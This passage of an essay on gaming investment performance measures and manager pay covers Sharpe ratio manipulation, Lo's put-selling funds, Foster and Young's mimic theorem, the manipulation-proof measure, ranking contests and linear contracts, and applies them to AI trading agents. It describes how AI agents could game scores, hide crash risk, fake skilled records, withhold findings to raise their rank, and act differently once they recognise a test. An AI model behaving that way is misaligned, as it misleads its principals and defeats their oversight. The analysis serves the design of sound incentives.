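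Very large positions make the earlier returns negligible in both the average and the standard deviation. If 40% of the period is over, the ratio for the whole period approaches 0.43, however much the agent has already lost. The agent therefore has the strongest reason to gamble just after losing the principal's money. Nof1 showed the models in its Alpha Arena contest their Sharpe ratios to discourage wild risks, but seeing the ratio encourages such risks if a model is behind and cares about its final ratio. This is an inference from the formula, and the contest's published rankings can't show whether any model acted on it.

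### Funds that sold crash insurance

*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) uses actual market prices from 1992 to 1999 to calculate the returns of a hypothetical fund called Capital Decimation Partners. The fund starts with $10 million and every month sells put options on the S&P 500 that expire within three months and have strike prices about 7% below the index. In its first trade, on 20 December 1991, the index is at 387 and the fund sells 2,300 puts with a strike price of 360, collecting a premium of about $1.06 million. Four weeks later the index has risen to 419, and the fund is up $805,000. If the index had instead fallen 20% from 387 by the time the options expired, the fund would have owed about $11.6 million, more than its capital and the premium combined.

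No such fall happened in those eight years. An investment in the fund grew about 27-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for the index. The fund lost money in 6 of the 96 months, while the index lost money in 36, and its Sharpe ratio was 1.94, compared with 0.98 for the index. Its worst months were August and September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. It lost 18.3% and 16.2% in those months but still gained 87.3% in 1998.

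A principal who sees the trades in Lo's first fund will soon notice the sold puts. Lo therefore describes a second fund that holds only stocks and cash. It held 5,850 shares of one of its 500 stocks when the price was $40.25, and 33,013 a week later, after the price had dropped to $36.50. It bought whenever the price fell and sold when it rose, in amounts that reproduce the payoff of a put sold on 10 million shares with a strike price of $25. Someone reading the fund's list of positions would probably think it was run by a contrarian investor. Other strategies without options have similar payoffs. Goetzmann and colleagues cite studies that found that the returns of small companies relative to large ones resemble those of sold puts, as do the returns of merger arbitrage, which means betting that announced takeovers will go through.

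Forbidding an AI agent to trade options therefore won't keep it from selling crash insurance, and a log of its positions may not show that it does. However, a principal can run copies of the agent through many invented crashes and see what they buy as prices fall, which is impossible with a human manager. The agent may still trade differently in a real crash, particularly if it recognises the test.

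Real hedge funds often carry this kind of risk. *Risks and Portfolio Decisions Involving Hedge Funds* found that many stock-oriented fund strategies pay off like a sold put on the market index, and that their recent performance looked significantly better than their long-run performance. Lo estimated separate betas for rising and falling markets from monthly index returns between January 1996 and November 1999. Hedge funds investing in emerging-market stocks had a beta of 0.16 when the S&P 500 rose and 1.49 when it fell. A single beta averages the two and understates how much the funds lose when the market falls. Estimating separate betas, or adding an option strategy's return to the regression as a factor, can reveal this risk, but only if the record includes some bad months.

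Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund firm, boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Goetzmann and colleagues retell, the ratio apparently came partly from selling puts on US stock indexes. The firm's manager, Conrad Seghers, reportedly promised gains of 1% to 2% a month as long as markets did not fall, and losses only if the stocks behind the options dropped by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million.

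Legal documents show that the case was about false reporting as well as option selling. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2004) alleges that the account holding most of the funds' assets made no trades between June and November 2000 and was over 90% in cash, and that Seghers caused statements to investors for those months to overstate the assets by 13% to 38%. The complaint also describes a loss of more than $10.4 million on Nasdaq 100 options from March to mid-July 2001, and a letter that October in which Integral admitted that one fund had probably lost over 90% of its value. The SEC's *Conrad P. Seghers and James R. Dickey* (2006) reports that a jury found Seghers liable for fraud in March 2006. The SEC's *In the Matter of Conrad P. Seghers* (2007) barred him from working with investment advisers, and puts the overstatement at 47% to 77%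 in the statements for June to September 2001. The case is therefore weaker evidence about option selling than the newspaper's account suggests, and better evidence that a principal who sees only returns cannot tell a steady strategy from a false report.

In February 2018, a mutual fund and several private funds lost more than $1 billion by selling short-dated options on S&P 500 futures, according to the law firm Vedder Price's *SEC Settles Charges Against Fund Advisers and Portfolio Managers for Alleged Misrepresentations*. The SEC accused the funds' advisers and portfolio managers of misrepresenting the risks, and they settled without admitting or denying the accusations.

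### A score that uninformed trading cannot raise

In 2007 Goetzmann and colleagues showed that gaming can substantially raise the popular performance measures even when trading is expensive. They also found that one measure, which they call the manipulation-proof performance measure (MPPM), resists gaming under certain conditions.

*Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* (Maillard, 2017) lists the three kinds of manipulation that such a measure has to resist. An agent can change the distribution of its returns, for example by selling options. It can exploit a measure that assumes constant risk by changing its risk over time, for example by borrowing more after a bad start. It can also trade so that estimates from a limited record are wrong. For instance, it might sell options so unlikely to pay out that its record shows the same small gain every month and a standard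 deviation of zero. Rácz points out that such a record occurs with positive probability, so the strategy's expected Sharpe ratio is infinite.

Rácz sets out four requirements. The measure must give every portfolio a single score, and the score must depend on percentage returns and not on the amount of money. Only an informed investor should expect a higher score from departing from the benchmark. Finally, the measure must be consistent with the way prices form in a market in equilibrium. Goetzmann and colleagues derive four properties from these requirements:

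- The score increases with each return, so it recognises a riskless profit.
- It is concave, which means that each additional point of return adds less than the one before. A gamble with an average of zero therefore lowers it, and leverage alone does not raise it without limit.
- It is time-separable: every month adds its own term, which does not depend on the other months. An agent that has lost money cannot repair its score by gambling, because the terms for the bad months stay as they are.
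- The term for each month is a power of that month's return, which makes it consistent with equilibrium prices.

The formula is

Θ = 1 / [(1 − ρ) × Δt] × ln( (1/T) × Σ [(1 + rₜ) / (1 + r_f,t)]^(1−ρ) )

The sum runs over the T periods in the record. Δt is the length of a period in years (1/12 for monthly returns), rₜ is the portfolio's return in period t, and r_f,t is the risk-free rate for that period. The risk parameter ρ determines how heavily losses count. Apart from a constant factor, the expression inside the sum is a power utility function, which economists use to describe how much an investor values different levels of wealth. The logarithm and the factor in front convert the average utility into an annual rate. A score of 5% means an investor with that utility function would value the portfolio as much as a safe asset paying 5 percentage points a year more than the risk-free rate,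 continuously compounded.

The proof that trading without information cannot raise the expected utility takes two steps. Write b for one plus the benchmark's return, divided by one plus the risk-free rate, and y for the same quantity for any other portfolio that an uninformed agent could buy. Let u be the utility function and u′ its slope. Because u is concave, it never rises above its tangent, so

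u(y) ≤ u(b) + u′(b) × (y − b)

in every outcome. Now suppose that the benchmark is the portfolio that an investor with risk parameter ρ would choose at current prices. Then u′(b) is proportional to p̂/p. Averaging the last term over all outcomes with their true probabilities therefore gives the difference between the risk-neutral expected values of y and b, times a constant. That difference is zero, because at market prices every portfolio has the same risk-neutral expected return, the risk-free rate. So the expected utility of y is at most that of b. The argument covers every option strategy, because it places no restriction on the shape of y.

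In the three-outcome market, a ρ of 1.85 fits the prices well. With that ρ and the true probabilities, the index has an expected MPPM score of 2.9% and the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio has one of 2.6%, so the MPPM reverses the Sharpe ratio's ranking.

As ρ approaches 1, the score approaches the average logarithm of the excess growth factor, which is the rate at which money in the account compounds relative to a safe investment. Larger values of ρ penalize risk more. According to Maillard, the rating company Morningstar compares mutual funds using nearly the same formula, with ρ = 3. Morningstar's version gives the result as an ordinary annual return, so a continuously compounded 10.4% becomes about 10.9%.

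### Two funds that average 1% a month

Suppose fund A's monthly return alternates between 4% above the risk-free rate and 2% below it. Fund B sells crash insurance and earns an excess return of 1.5% in 59 months out of 60 and −28.5% in the other. Both funds have an average excess return of 1% a month. With ρ = 3 and monthly data, the MPPM is −6 times the logarithm of the average of 1/(1 + x)², where x is the monthly excess return. For fund A, that average is (0.9246 + 1.0412) / 2 = 0.9829, so the score is 10.4% a year. For fund B, it is (59 × 0.9707 + 1.9561) / 60 = 0.9871, so the score is 7.8% a year.

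| | Fund A | Fund B | Fund B if the record misses the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio, annualised | 1.15 | 0.90 | Infinite |
| MPPM at half the position size | 5.6% | 5.2% | 9.0% |
| MPPM | 10.4% | 7.8% | 17.9% |
| MPPM at twice the position size | 17.5% | −10.1% | 35.5% |

When the record includes the crash, the Sharpe ratio also ranks fund A first. But the Sharpe ratio doesn't change with position size, whereas fund B's MPPM turns sharply negative when the fund doubles its positions and loses 57% in the crash. A return of −100% in any month would make the MPPM minus infinity. An agent scored on the MPPM therefore has a strong reason to limit the size of any bet that could ruin the account, provided it expects the bad month to fall within the scoring period.

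If a crash has a 1 in 60 chance of happening each month, a five-year record contains no crash with probability (59/60)^60, or 36%. In those records, fund B scores 17.9% and beats fund A by 7.5 points. Each crash takes about 10 points off fund B's score, so two crashes bring it to −2.1%. Averaged over all possible five-year records, fund B scores about 7.9%, below fund A's 10.4%. The average therefore ranks the funds correctly, even though fund B has the better score in more than a third of the records.

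The record of Lo's fund, for example, contains no catastrophe. With ρ = 3 and a risk-free rate of 0.4% a month, the fund's MPPM score over its 96 monthly returns is about 33% a year, compared with about 10% for the S&P 500. The record includes the losses of 1998, but the gains in other months far outweigh them. One additional month with a loss of about 53% would have lowered the fund's score to that of the index.

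### Choosing the risk parameter

The proof above requires a ρ at which the benchmark is the best portfolio for an uninformed investor. Rácz gives the formula

ρ = [ln E(1 + r_b) − ln(1 + r_f)] / Var[ln(1 + r_b)]

where r_b is the return of the benchmark. If an index earns 6 points a year more than the risk-free rate and has a volatility of 16%, ρ is roughly 0.06 / 0.0256, or 2.3. Nobody knows the expected return of an index precisely, so this figure is a rough one. Empirical estimates of investors' risk aversion range from 0.2 to 10. Goetzmann and colleagues used values from 2 to 4, which by Rácz's account correspond to portfolios with leverage between 1.75 and 0.75, and cover most funds.

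If the principal chooses ρ poorly, an agent can again raise its score by changing its leverage. An uninformed agent that holds L times its money in that index has an expected score of about 6L − 1.28ρL² points. At ρ = 1, the agent does best by holding 2.3 times its money in the index, which raises its score from 4.7 to 7.0 points. At ρ = 4, it does best by keeping about 40% of its money in cash, which raises its score from 0.9 to 1.8. The gain is limited in both cases, unlike the gain from leverage when the principal rewards raw return.

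Even with ρ = 2.3, an agent that holds the index has an expected score of about 3 points a year, so the MPPM alone doesn't meet the condition that no effortless strategy has a positive expected score. A principal can fix this by subtracting the benchmark's MPPM for the same period from the agent's.

The choice of ρ can also change the ranking. Rácz calculated scores for 32 Hungarian funds from seven years of daily returns, up to April 2017. One of them, OTP EMDA, ranked 8th with ρ = 2, 10th with ρ = 3 and 16th with ρ = 4, as its score dropped from 4.35% to just below zero. The principal should therefore announce ρ in advance, for the same reason it should announce the benchmark in advance.

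Maillard studied how much of the MPPM's risk penalty comes from extreme returns. For returns that follow a bell curve, the penalty is half of ρ times the variance (volatility squared). With ρ = 3 and a monthly volatility of 6% (about 21% a year), this is 0.54 points a month, or 6.5 points a year. Maillard then varied the skewness, which is negative when the largest deviations from the average are losses, and the kurtosis, which is high when extreme returns are common. Lowering the skewness by one unit raised the penalty by only about 3%, or 0.2 points a year. Raising the kurtosis by one unit increased it by less than 0.1%. Both effects grow quickly with volatility and ρ.

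Fund B has a skewness of −7.6, far below the lowest value Maillard examined (about −2), and its tail lowers its score more. Its score is roughly 4 points below its average return. Variance accounts for about 2.7 of those points, and the shape of the distribution accounts for most of the rest. At half the position size, the two funds' MPPM scores differ by only 0.4 points. That small difference is right for an investor whose attitude to risk matches ρ = 3, because such an investor can bear a 14% loss once in five years. A principal that could not survive such a loss needs a higher ρ or a separate limit on losses. With ρ = 4 and full-sized positions, fund A scores 9.8% and fund B scores 5.6%.

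### What "manipulation-proof" covers

The guarantee is that no combination of options, leverage and timing gives an agent a higher expected utility than holding the benchmark, provided that the agent has no private information, trades at fair market prices and reports its returns truthfully, and that ρ fits the benchmark. The logarithm in the formula slightly raises the expected score when the record is uncertain, which is why fund B's average score over all records is 7.9% and not 7.8%, but the effect is small here. If an option's price is higher than the benchmark and ρ imply, an agent can raise its expected score by selling the option, without doing any research. This may be partly why Lo's fund did so well, although eight years without a market collapse would also explain it.

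The MPPM's guarantee does not cover false reports. Its formula implies that smoothing reported returns can raise the score, because a concave function rewards steadiness, although Rácz writes that smoothing cannot do this. If fund A reported its compound average of 0.955% every month instead of +4% and −2%, an investor would end up with the same money, but the score would rise from 10.4% to 11.4%. An agent that values its own rarely traded assets could do this without trading.

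The MPPM can still help find such records through the doubt ratio, which Brown and colleagues developed in 2010 and Rácz describes. The principal calculates the score with ρ = 2 and with ρ = 3, divides the first by the difference between the two, and adds 2. The result estimates how risk-averse an investor would have to be not to want more of the fund. It is about 23 for fund A and 8 for fund B. When the record misses the crash, the returns do not vary, so both scores are the same and the doubt ratio is infinite. Among 1,710 hedge funds, Brown and colleagues found 34 with a ratio significantly above 150, and other statistical tests had also flagged about 80% of those. The principal can use extreme values to choose which agents to examine before rewarding them, but such values do not distinguish fraud from tail risk or from real skill at a very steady strategy.

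The guarantee also doesn't cover rewards based on the score. If a principal pays a bonus for a score above 15% and nothing otherwise, fund B collects the bonus in 36% of five-year periods and fund A never does. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* makes the same distinction: some performance measures cannot be manipulated, but managers without skill can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance.

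## How bonuses and rankings pay for imitated skill

A principal can turn a sound score into a reward that encourages gaming. According to *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), hedge fund managers usually receive 1% to 2% of the money under management each year, plus a bonus that is most often 20% of any gain above a benchmark. If the fund loses money, the manager pays nothing back.

Suppose a manager runs $100 million and makes a bet that wins or loses $10 million with equal probability. Before any bonus, the bet earns the investors nothing on average. The investors pay the manager a $2 million bonus after a win and nothing after a loss, so the expected bonus is $1 million. Tripling the bet raises the expected bonus, and so the investors' expected loss, to $3 million.

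Ordinary portfolio risk has the same effect. If the fund's return above the benchmark follows a bell curve centered on zero, the expected bonus is about 8% of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 16 points, that is $1.28 million a year, and doubling the risk adds another $1.28 million. Research that raises the average return by 2 points adds only $210,000, because part of its value is in reducing shortfalls in bad years, which doesn't affect the manager's bonus.

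The bonus is in effect a call option on the fund's gains, so it is worth more when the outcomes are more spread out. *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps* (Chondrogiannis et al., 2022) shows that sudden price jumps can also put the interests of a manager with a one-sided bonus in conflict with those of the investors.

A better metric doesn't solve this. The MPPM penalizes gambling, but a bonus with no deduction for low scores cancels that penalty. If the principal pays for every point above fund A's score, fund B, which sells crash insurance, gets a bonus on 2.7 points on average, while fund A gets no bonus.

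### Copying a skilled manager's returns

Foster and Young proved that an agent without skill, which they call a mimic, can copy the returns of any skilled manager for a time without knowing how the manager produces them. Lo's fund, which sold puts every month, also looked skilled for years, but its returns depended on the market, whereas a mimic can choose its returns in advance.

Let x be the factor by which a manager multiplies the benchmark's growth in one period, so x = 1.1 means 10% more than the benchmark. An agent has no skill if no strategy gives it an average x above 1. Suppose a mimic has $100 million, the benchmark is a safe bond, and the target is x = 1.1.

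1. The mimic finds an option that pays $1 if a stock index ends the day below a certain level, and nothing otherwise. It chooses the level so that the option costs v = 1 − 1/x dollars, here about 9.1 cents.
2. It sells 110 million of these options and collects $10 million.
3. It puts all $110 million into the bond. That is exactly enough to pay every buyer if the index ends below the level.
4. If the index ends above the level, the mimic owes nothing and holds $110 million of the bond instead of $100 million. It does nothing more until the end of the year. If the index ends below the level, the buyers take everything and the fund is empty.

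In step 2, the fund sells as many options as it can always pay out on. If it has w dollars and sells q options, it then holds w + vq and may owe q, so q = w / (1 − v) = xw.

The price v is the risk-neutral probability that the options pay out (ignoring a day's interest). Since stocks pay a risk premium, the true probability of a fall is no higher than that. The mimic therefore survives the year with a probability of at least 1 − v, which equals 1/x. If it repeats the trade every year, it produces the whole target sequence with a probability of at least

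1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

or one divided by the compounded excess return. Faking 10% a year for five years multiplies the fund by 1.1⁵ = 1.61 relative to the benchmark, so it succeeds at least 62% of the time. Foster and Young give the probabilities for other targets:

| Faked excess return per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
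| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

The mimic can also copy excess returns over a stock index by selling options that pay in shares of the index. If none come due, it holds x times as many shares as before. Until the crash, a regression of its returns shows a beta close to 1 and a steady alpha. More frequent reports don't help the principal, because a daily target is so small that the mimic almost always hits it, and the daily probabilities of success multiply to the same yearly probability.

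The proof assumes that the mimic can sell these options at a fair price and without trading costs. Large trading costs would lower its chances. The mimic doesn't need this exact option, however, because selling one ordinary option and buying another with a slightly different strike price approximates it.

The theorem also covers pay. Under any contract that never charges the manager, the mimic's expected fee per dollar of expected fund value is at least as high as the skilled manager's. Foster and Young give the example of a $100 million fund, a bond that yields 5%, and a fee of 2% plus 20% of the excess. A skilled manager who beats the bond by 10% every year earns over $80 million in ten years, while the mimic's expected earnings are over $40 million. The mimic's investors get an expected return of 0.4% a year after fees, when they could have earned 5% from the bond. New investors also join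 the mimic's fund as fast as the skilled manager's, because the two records are identical until the crash.

### Repairs to the pay scheme

With a high-water mark, the manager gets a bonus only when the fund exceeds its highest past value, so the manager can't collect twice for the same gain after a loss. But a mimic invested in bonds has no ordinary losses, so its fund sets a new high every year until it collapses. Foster and Young add that a manager whose fund has crashed can start another under a new name. Even with a high-water mark, the bonus rewards gains without penalizing losses, and Goetzmann, Ingersoll and Ross found in *High Water Marks* (1998) that the bonus is a large share of the manager's pay when volatility is high.

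Paying the bonus only at the end leaves time for the fund to crash first. In Foster and Young's example, the mimic fakes 10% a year for ten years and has a 38.6% chance of surviving. By then the fund has grown to $352 million, and the bonus is $43.3 million. Foster and Young call this the expected bonus, but the mimic receives it only if the fund survives. Multiplying it by the probability of survival gives an expected bonus of $16.7 million, with a present value of about $10 million at a 5% interest rate. Their conclusion still holds, because that is a lot for an agent with no skill, and the mimic also collects the yearly 2%.

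A clawback takes back earlier bonuses after a loss. Even a perfect one can't take back more than the agent has received, so at best it leaves the mimic with the same amount as a bonus paid only at the end would.

Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund means a crash hurts them too, but it may not deter a mimic, because the mimic's strategy is roughly a fair bet. If it puts in $10 million and fakes returns of 10% a year for five years, it has a 62% chance of ending with $16.1 million and a 38% chance of ending with nothing, which averages to $10 million (before the bond's interest). So on average it loses nothing on its stake, and it still collects fees from everyone else. It could also cancel the risk by making the opposite trades in a private account.

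A cautious person may refuse a 38% chance of losing $10 million. Foster and Young reply that a manager can run several funds under separate names, each betting on different events, so that total earnings stay close to their average. An equity stake probably still deters people who can't organise this.

Penalties come closest to working. Suppose the manager has to deposit $10 million, which the investors keep if the fund crashes. A mimic that fakes 10% a year for five years collects its fee with a probability of 62.1% and loses the deposit with a probability of 37.9%. It breaks even at a fee of 10 × 0.379 / 0.621 = $6.1 million. A skilled manager never loses the deposit, but could have invested the $10 million privately and turned it into $16.1 million. The skilled manager therefore also wants at least $6.1 million. In general, with X for the compounded excess return, both take the job only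 if

fee > deposit × (X − 1)

so any penalty that keeps out the mimics keeps out the skilled managers they copy. This argument needs a skilled manager who can earn the same return on private money, and a mimic that cares only about averages.

*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone, because the two have the same returns before the crash. Their holdings do differ, since the mimic owes money on the options it sold. Foster and Young argue in *The Not-So-Real-McCoy* (2008) that the only solution is for funds to be far more open about what they do.

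This argument implies that a principal needs to see the agent's positions, but that may not be enough, because an agent can imitate a sold put with ordinary stock trades, as Lo's second fund did. The principal would also have to study how the agent trades as prices change.

Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding trading skills without inducing gambling*, are more hopeful about contracts than Foster and Young. In their model, even skilled managers may give up good trades and take hidden tail risk to look better temporarily, particularly if they are impatient. Makarov and Plantin propose long-term contracts that deter this by changing when the manager is paid. The two results are compatible because deterring gambling is a different task from telling skilled managers from unskilled ones.

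### AI agents and penalties

Foster and Young wrote about people who decide whether to run a fund, so applying their theorem to AI agents takes some inference. The part about returns should carry over unchanged, because it depends on option prices and not on who trades. An AI agent with access to an options market could fake the same record with the same probability, even without intending to deceive. Foster and Young note that investors fare equally badly with a con artist and with a manager who sincerely believes in a worthless strategy, and training that rewards good records could produce an agent that resembles the sincere manager.

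The argument about penalties probably does not carry over to training. It relies on a skilled manager who can decline the contract and invest the deposit elsewhere, whereas an AI agent in training can't decline to take part and has no other use for a deposit. The developer can also make the agent's reward as negative as they like. In the earlier example, the five-year mimic with $100 million has a 62.1% chance of earning a $12.2 million bonus, which is 20% of its $61 million excess. A penalty of $20 million, or 20% of the money lost, in the other 37.9% of cases brings its expected reward to zero. The developer therefore only has to penalize losses at the same rate as it rewards gains.

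The penalty works only if crashes occur during training. If the agent sells options that pay out once in 10,000 episodes and trains for 1,000, it will most likely never receive the penalty. A developer who clips extreme rewards to keep training stable also restores some of the limited liability, since a total loss then reduces the agent's reward no more than a moderate loss does.

After deployment, the agent has no wealth for the principal to take. The principal can retrain it or switch it off, but we can't assume that this possibility affects its behavior, so any caution would have to come from training. The company that sells the agent does have wealth, and if it charges 20% of gains and nothing for losses, Foster and Young's theorem applies to the company directly. The company can also run many agents under different names, just as a mimic can run a family of funds to make its income steady.

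### Prizes for the top of a ranking

A principal who rewards or hires the top scorer among many agents favors high variance, even without a bonus formula. Suppose a skilled agent has an average score of 3 points and a standard deviation of 5. It competes with 20 unskilled agents that gamble, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 20. The best gambler scores about 37 points on average. The skilled agent comes first less than once in 1,000 contests. Otherwise, the principal hires a gambler whose expected score next year is zero.

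Ranking agents by return favours risk-taking even when the agents don't know about the ranking. If a developer trains 100 versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest return, they are more likely to keep a version that takes large risks. Agents that know their rank have a further reason to gamble, because finishing last is usually no worse for them than finishing second.

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) looked for this behaviour among fund managers whose pay depended on relative performance. According to *M6 Investment Challenge* (Staněk, 2024), they found that managers who were behind at mid-year chose more volatile portfolios for the second half than those who were ahead. *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) used daily instead of monthly returns and did not find the effect.

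Experiments give clearer results. In two that Staněk cites, contestants who wanted to reach a top rank chose assets with a small chance of a large gain. Those who wanted to keep a top rank chose assets with a small chance of a large loss, which is the kind of risk a mimic takes.

The M6 competition provides unusually detailed evidence on rankings. From March 2022 to February 2023, teams forecast the relative returns of 50 stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds and submitted a portfolio every four weeks. The organisers scored each portfolio by its return divided by the standard deviation of its daily returns. (Dividing this score by 15 gives roughly an annual Sharpe ratio with a risk-free rate of zero.) They gave prizes to the top five teams of the year and the top three of each quarter. In all, 163 teams took part for the whole year.

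Staněk tested whether the differences between the teams' scores could all be luck. With so many teams and only one year of data, the usual test found differences every time in simulations, even when there were none. A corrected version gave a p-value of 0.926, so the results are compatible with every team having the same expected score. This doesn't prove that no team had skill, because one year is short. But when every team picked its positions at random in simulations, the cutoff for the top 1% of scores was about 30, compared with about 26 in the real competition.

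Staněk then simulated how one team would fare with different strategies against 162 teams with random portfolios:

| Strategy | Expected score | Chance of first place | Chance of a top-20 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random portfolio | 3.0 | 0.6% | 12.3% |
| Equal amounts of every asset | 6.4 | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Some ability to predict returns | 11.8 | 1.5% | 26.9% |
| Portfolio built to come first | −6.8 | 1.9% | 12.6% |

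Holding equal amounts of everything has twice the expected score of a random portfolio, but it wins far less often because its results are rarely unusual. A strategy that loses money on average is the most likely to win, ahead of even a team whose predictions earn almost double the market portfolio's score.

Taking larger positions would not have helped in M6, since that scales the return and the standard deviation equally. A team had to do something different from the others, and because most teams bet mainly on rising prices, it could do this by selling assets short. Staněk worked out the best plan backwards from the last round, using only the team's distance from the leader. The team starts with mostly short positions. If it gets ahead, it buys what the others hold, which protects its lead because they then rise and fall together. If it is far behind near the end, it sells short again.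 This plan makes the team much more likely to finish at the very bottom.

When Staněk repeated the exercise with the real prices and the portfolios that teams had submitted, the plan won 5.9% of the time, about ten times as often as chance. Markets did poorly that year, which helps a strategy with many short positions, so the figure is probably too high for a normal year. In the actual rankings, teams with more than the median share of bets on rising prices took only one of the 25 top-five places over the year and its four quarters. Teams with many short positions were also common at the bottom. Some of these teams may not have been playing for rank, since anyone who bets against the majority ends up near one end of the table.

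*Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* (Staněk, 2024) explains how Staněk played for rank and won a combined contest for forecasting and investing. The model came fourth in forecasting, but it predicted which assets would move a lot, not in which direction, so it didn't help in choosing investments. Staněk therefore put the same small amount into each of the 100 assets and changed only the direction of the bets. Staněk bet on all 100 rising for the first four rounds, then bet against 10 of them for the next three. After slipping down the ranking, Staněk bet against all 100 in the eighth round, and prices happened to fall. Staněk then bet on all of them rising for the last four rounds to protect the new rank.

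The portfolio finished sixth. Staněk writes that this was mostly luck and unlikely to happen again, and estimates that playing for rank raised the chance of a top-20 place from 12% to at most 19%. Still, the contest was meant to connect forecasts with investments, and its overall winner had no information about which investments would do well. The organisers' analysis, *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023), found that participants took significantly more risk than their forecasts justified. The prizes may have caused this, but overconfidence would have the same effect.

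Rankings also distort forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) simulates a five-question tournament in which a forecaster who knows the true probabilities of all outcomes competes against 30 other players. Honest reporting puts this forecaster in the top three 13.5% of the time. Misreporting the forecast on one question can raise this to 16.2%, and overstating or understating uncertainty on two questions can raise it to 17.3%. If there is one prize for the best forecaster, predicting a surprising outcome can improve the chance of winning, because everyone else will have predicted the likely one. The incentive to distort the forecast on a single question becomes much weaker after about ten questions, so a longer tournament is a partial remedy.

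A harmless-looking adjustment can do more damage than a prize. Several platforms used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), where lower is better. They averaged it over the time a question was open and multiplied it by the share of that time for which the forecaster had a forecast in place. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year. If the event happens, the forecast p from those two weeks makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, p counts for only 2 weeks out of 52. The expected contribution of p is

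0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is lowest at p = 74%. A forecaster who believes 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 74%.

Comparing agents with one another also gives each of them a reason to make the others do worse. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster could enter bad forecasts from extra accounts to make their main account look better by comparison. They quote a top-ten forecaster on the platform Metaculus who began commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that it was better not to share. If a principal ranks several AI agents working on the same problem, an agent that learns to maximise its rank would have the same reason to withhold what it finds. Rewarding each agent for its own result, with the same share of losses as of gains, removes that reason.

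## Paying the agent a share of the value it adds

Economists call a reward that takes the same share of losses as of gains a linear contract. In Chassang's version, the agent receives

π = α × (w − w⁰)

where α is the agent's share, w is the wealth its portfolio produced, and w⁰ is what the default, the best portfolio on public information alone, would have produced. With a share of 20%, an agent that beats the default by $50,000 receives $10,000, and one that trails it by $50,000 owes $10,000.

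### Why uninformed trading earns nothing

Suppose the agent is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average reward. Without private information, it can't expect to beat the default, so its expected reward is at most zero. This limit applies to selling options, changing leverage and faking a skilled manager's record, since none of these requires private information. An agent that has private information can expect a positive reward whenever that information points to a better permitted portfolio.

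The contract also ties the agent's reward to the principal's gain. The principal keeps (1 − α) × (w − w⁰), which is always (1 − α)/α times the agent's reward. With a 20% share, the agent can expect to earn $1 only if the principal can expect to earn $4.

Chassang shows that only linear contracts guarantee that the agent profits exactly when the principal does. Rewards for accurate forecasts, for example, can pay an agent whose information doesn't help the principal. *Calibrated Incentive Contracts, Supplementary Material* (Chassang, 2013) describes one asset that always gains between 1% and 100% and another that never gains and can lose up to 99%. An agent that knows both returns in advance would earn a lot for its forecasts, but a linear contract would pay it nothing for this knowledge because the principal would have bought the first asset anyway.

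### If the default is not the best uninformed portfolio

Uninformed trading can earn a reward if the principal picks the wrong default. Suppose the account holds $1 million, the index has an expected return of 10%, government bills pay 4%, and the agent's share is 20%. If the principal uses bills as the default, an agent that only buys the index earns an expected $12,000 a year. Research that adds 2 percentage points of return earns the agent only $4,000 more.

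Using the index as the default removes that gain only if the agent can't borrow. If it can borrow at 4% and double its position, it again expects $12,000 for no work. The default has to have the highest expected return of any permitted portfolio, so with borrowing allowed it would be the index with as much leverage as the rules permit. Chassang's principal is risk-neutral and would accept that portfolio, but a cautious principal would not. A cautious principal has to forbid leverage, subtract the return from market exposure, or apply the contract to a score that penalizes risk, such as the MPPM.

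A default can also be too good. If it contains only companies that later stayed large, as the stock list in Wang's backtests does, an agent could do valuable research and still owe money.

### How large the share should be

Suppose research costs the agent $1,000 and adds $8,000 to the principal's expected wealth. With a 20% share, the agent receives $1,600, so the research is worth doing and the principal keeps $6,400. With a 10% share, the agent would receive only $800, so it would skip the research and the principal would gain nothing. The agent breaks even at 12.5%, so a principal who knew both the cost and the gain would offer slightly more than that and keep almost $7,000.

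A principal usually doesn't know the numbers, or what else the agent could do with its time. The agent might have a quick method that costs nothing and adds 3.1. With a 20% share, the agent would earn 0.62 from this method but keep only 0.6 after paying for the research, so it uses the quick method and the principal keeps about 2.5. The principal still gets at least 2.4, because the agent can always do the research and keep 0.6. Anything it does instead must earn it at least that much, and the principal always receives four times the agent's reward.

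If research costs c and adds V, the same argument guarantees the principal

(1 − α) × (V − c/α)

or zero if that is negative. The table shows how the guarantee changes with the share.

| Agent's share | Principal's gain if the agent's only choice is whether to do the research | Guaranteed gain whatever else the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| 35% | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 3.0 |

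A principal who worries about the agent's unknown alternatives should therefore offer more than one who is sure there are none. Chassang proves this guarantee for every process that might generate returns and information, and shows that no other contract has a better worst case over a suitable class of such processes. Selling the agent the whole gain for a fixed price would let the agent keep the full 8, but a principal who doesn't know what the agent's information is worth can't set that price. Any positive price is too high in some cases, and the agent will then decline.

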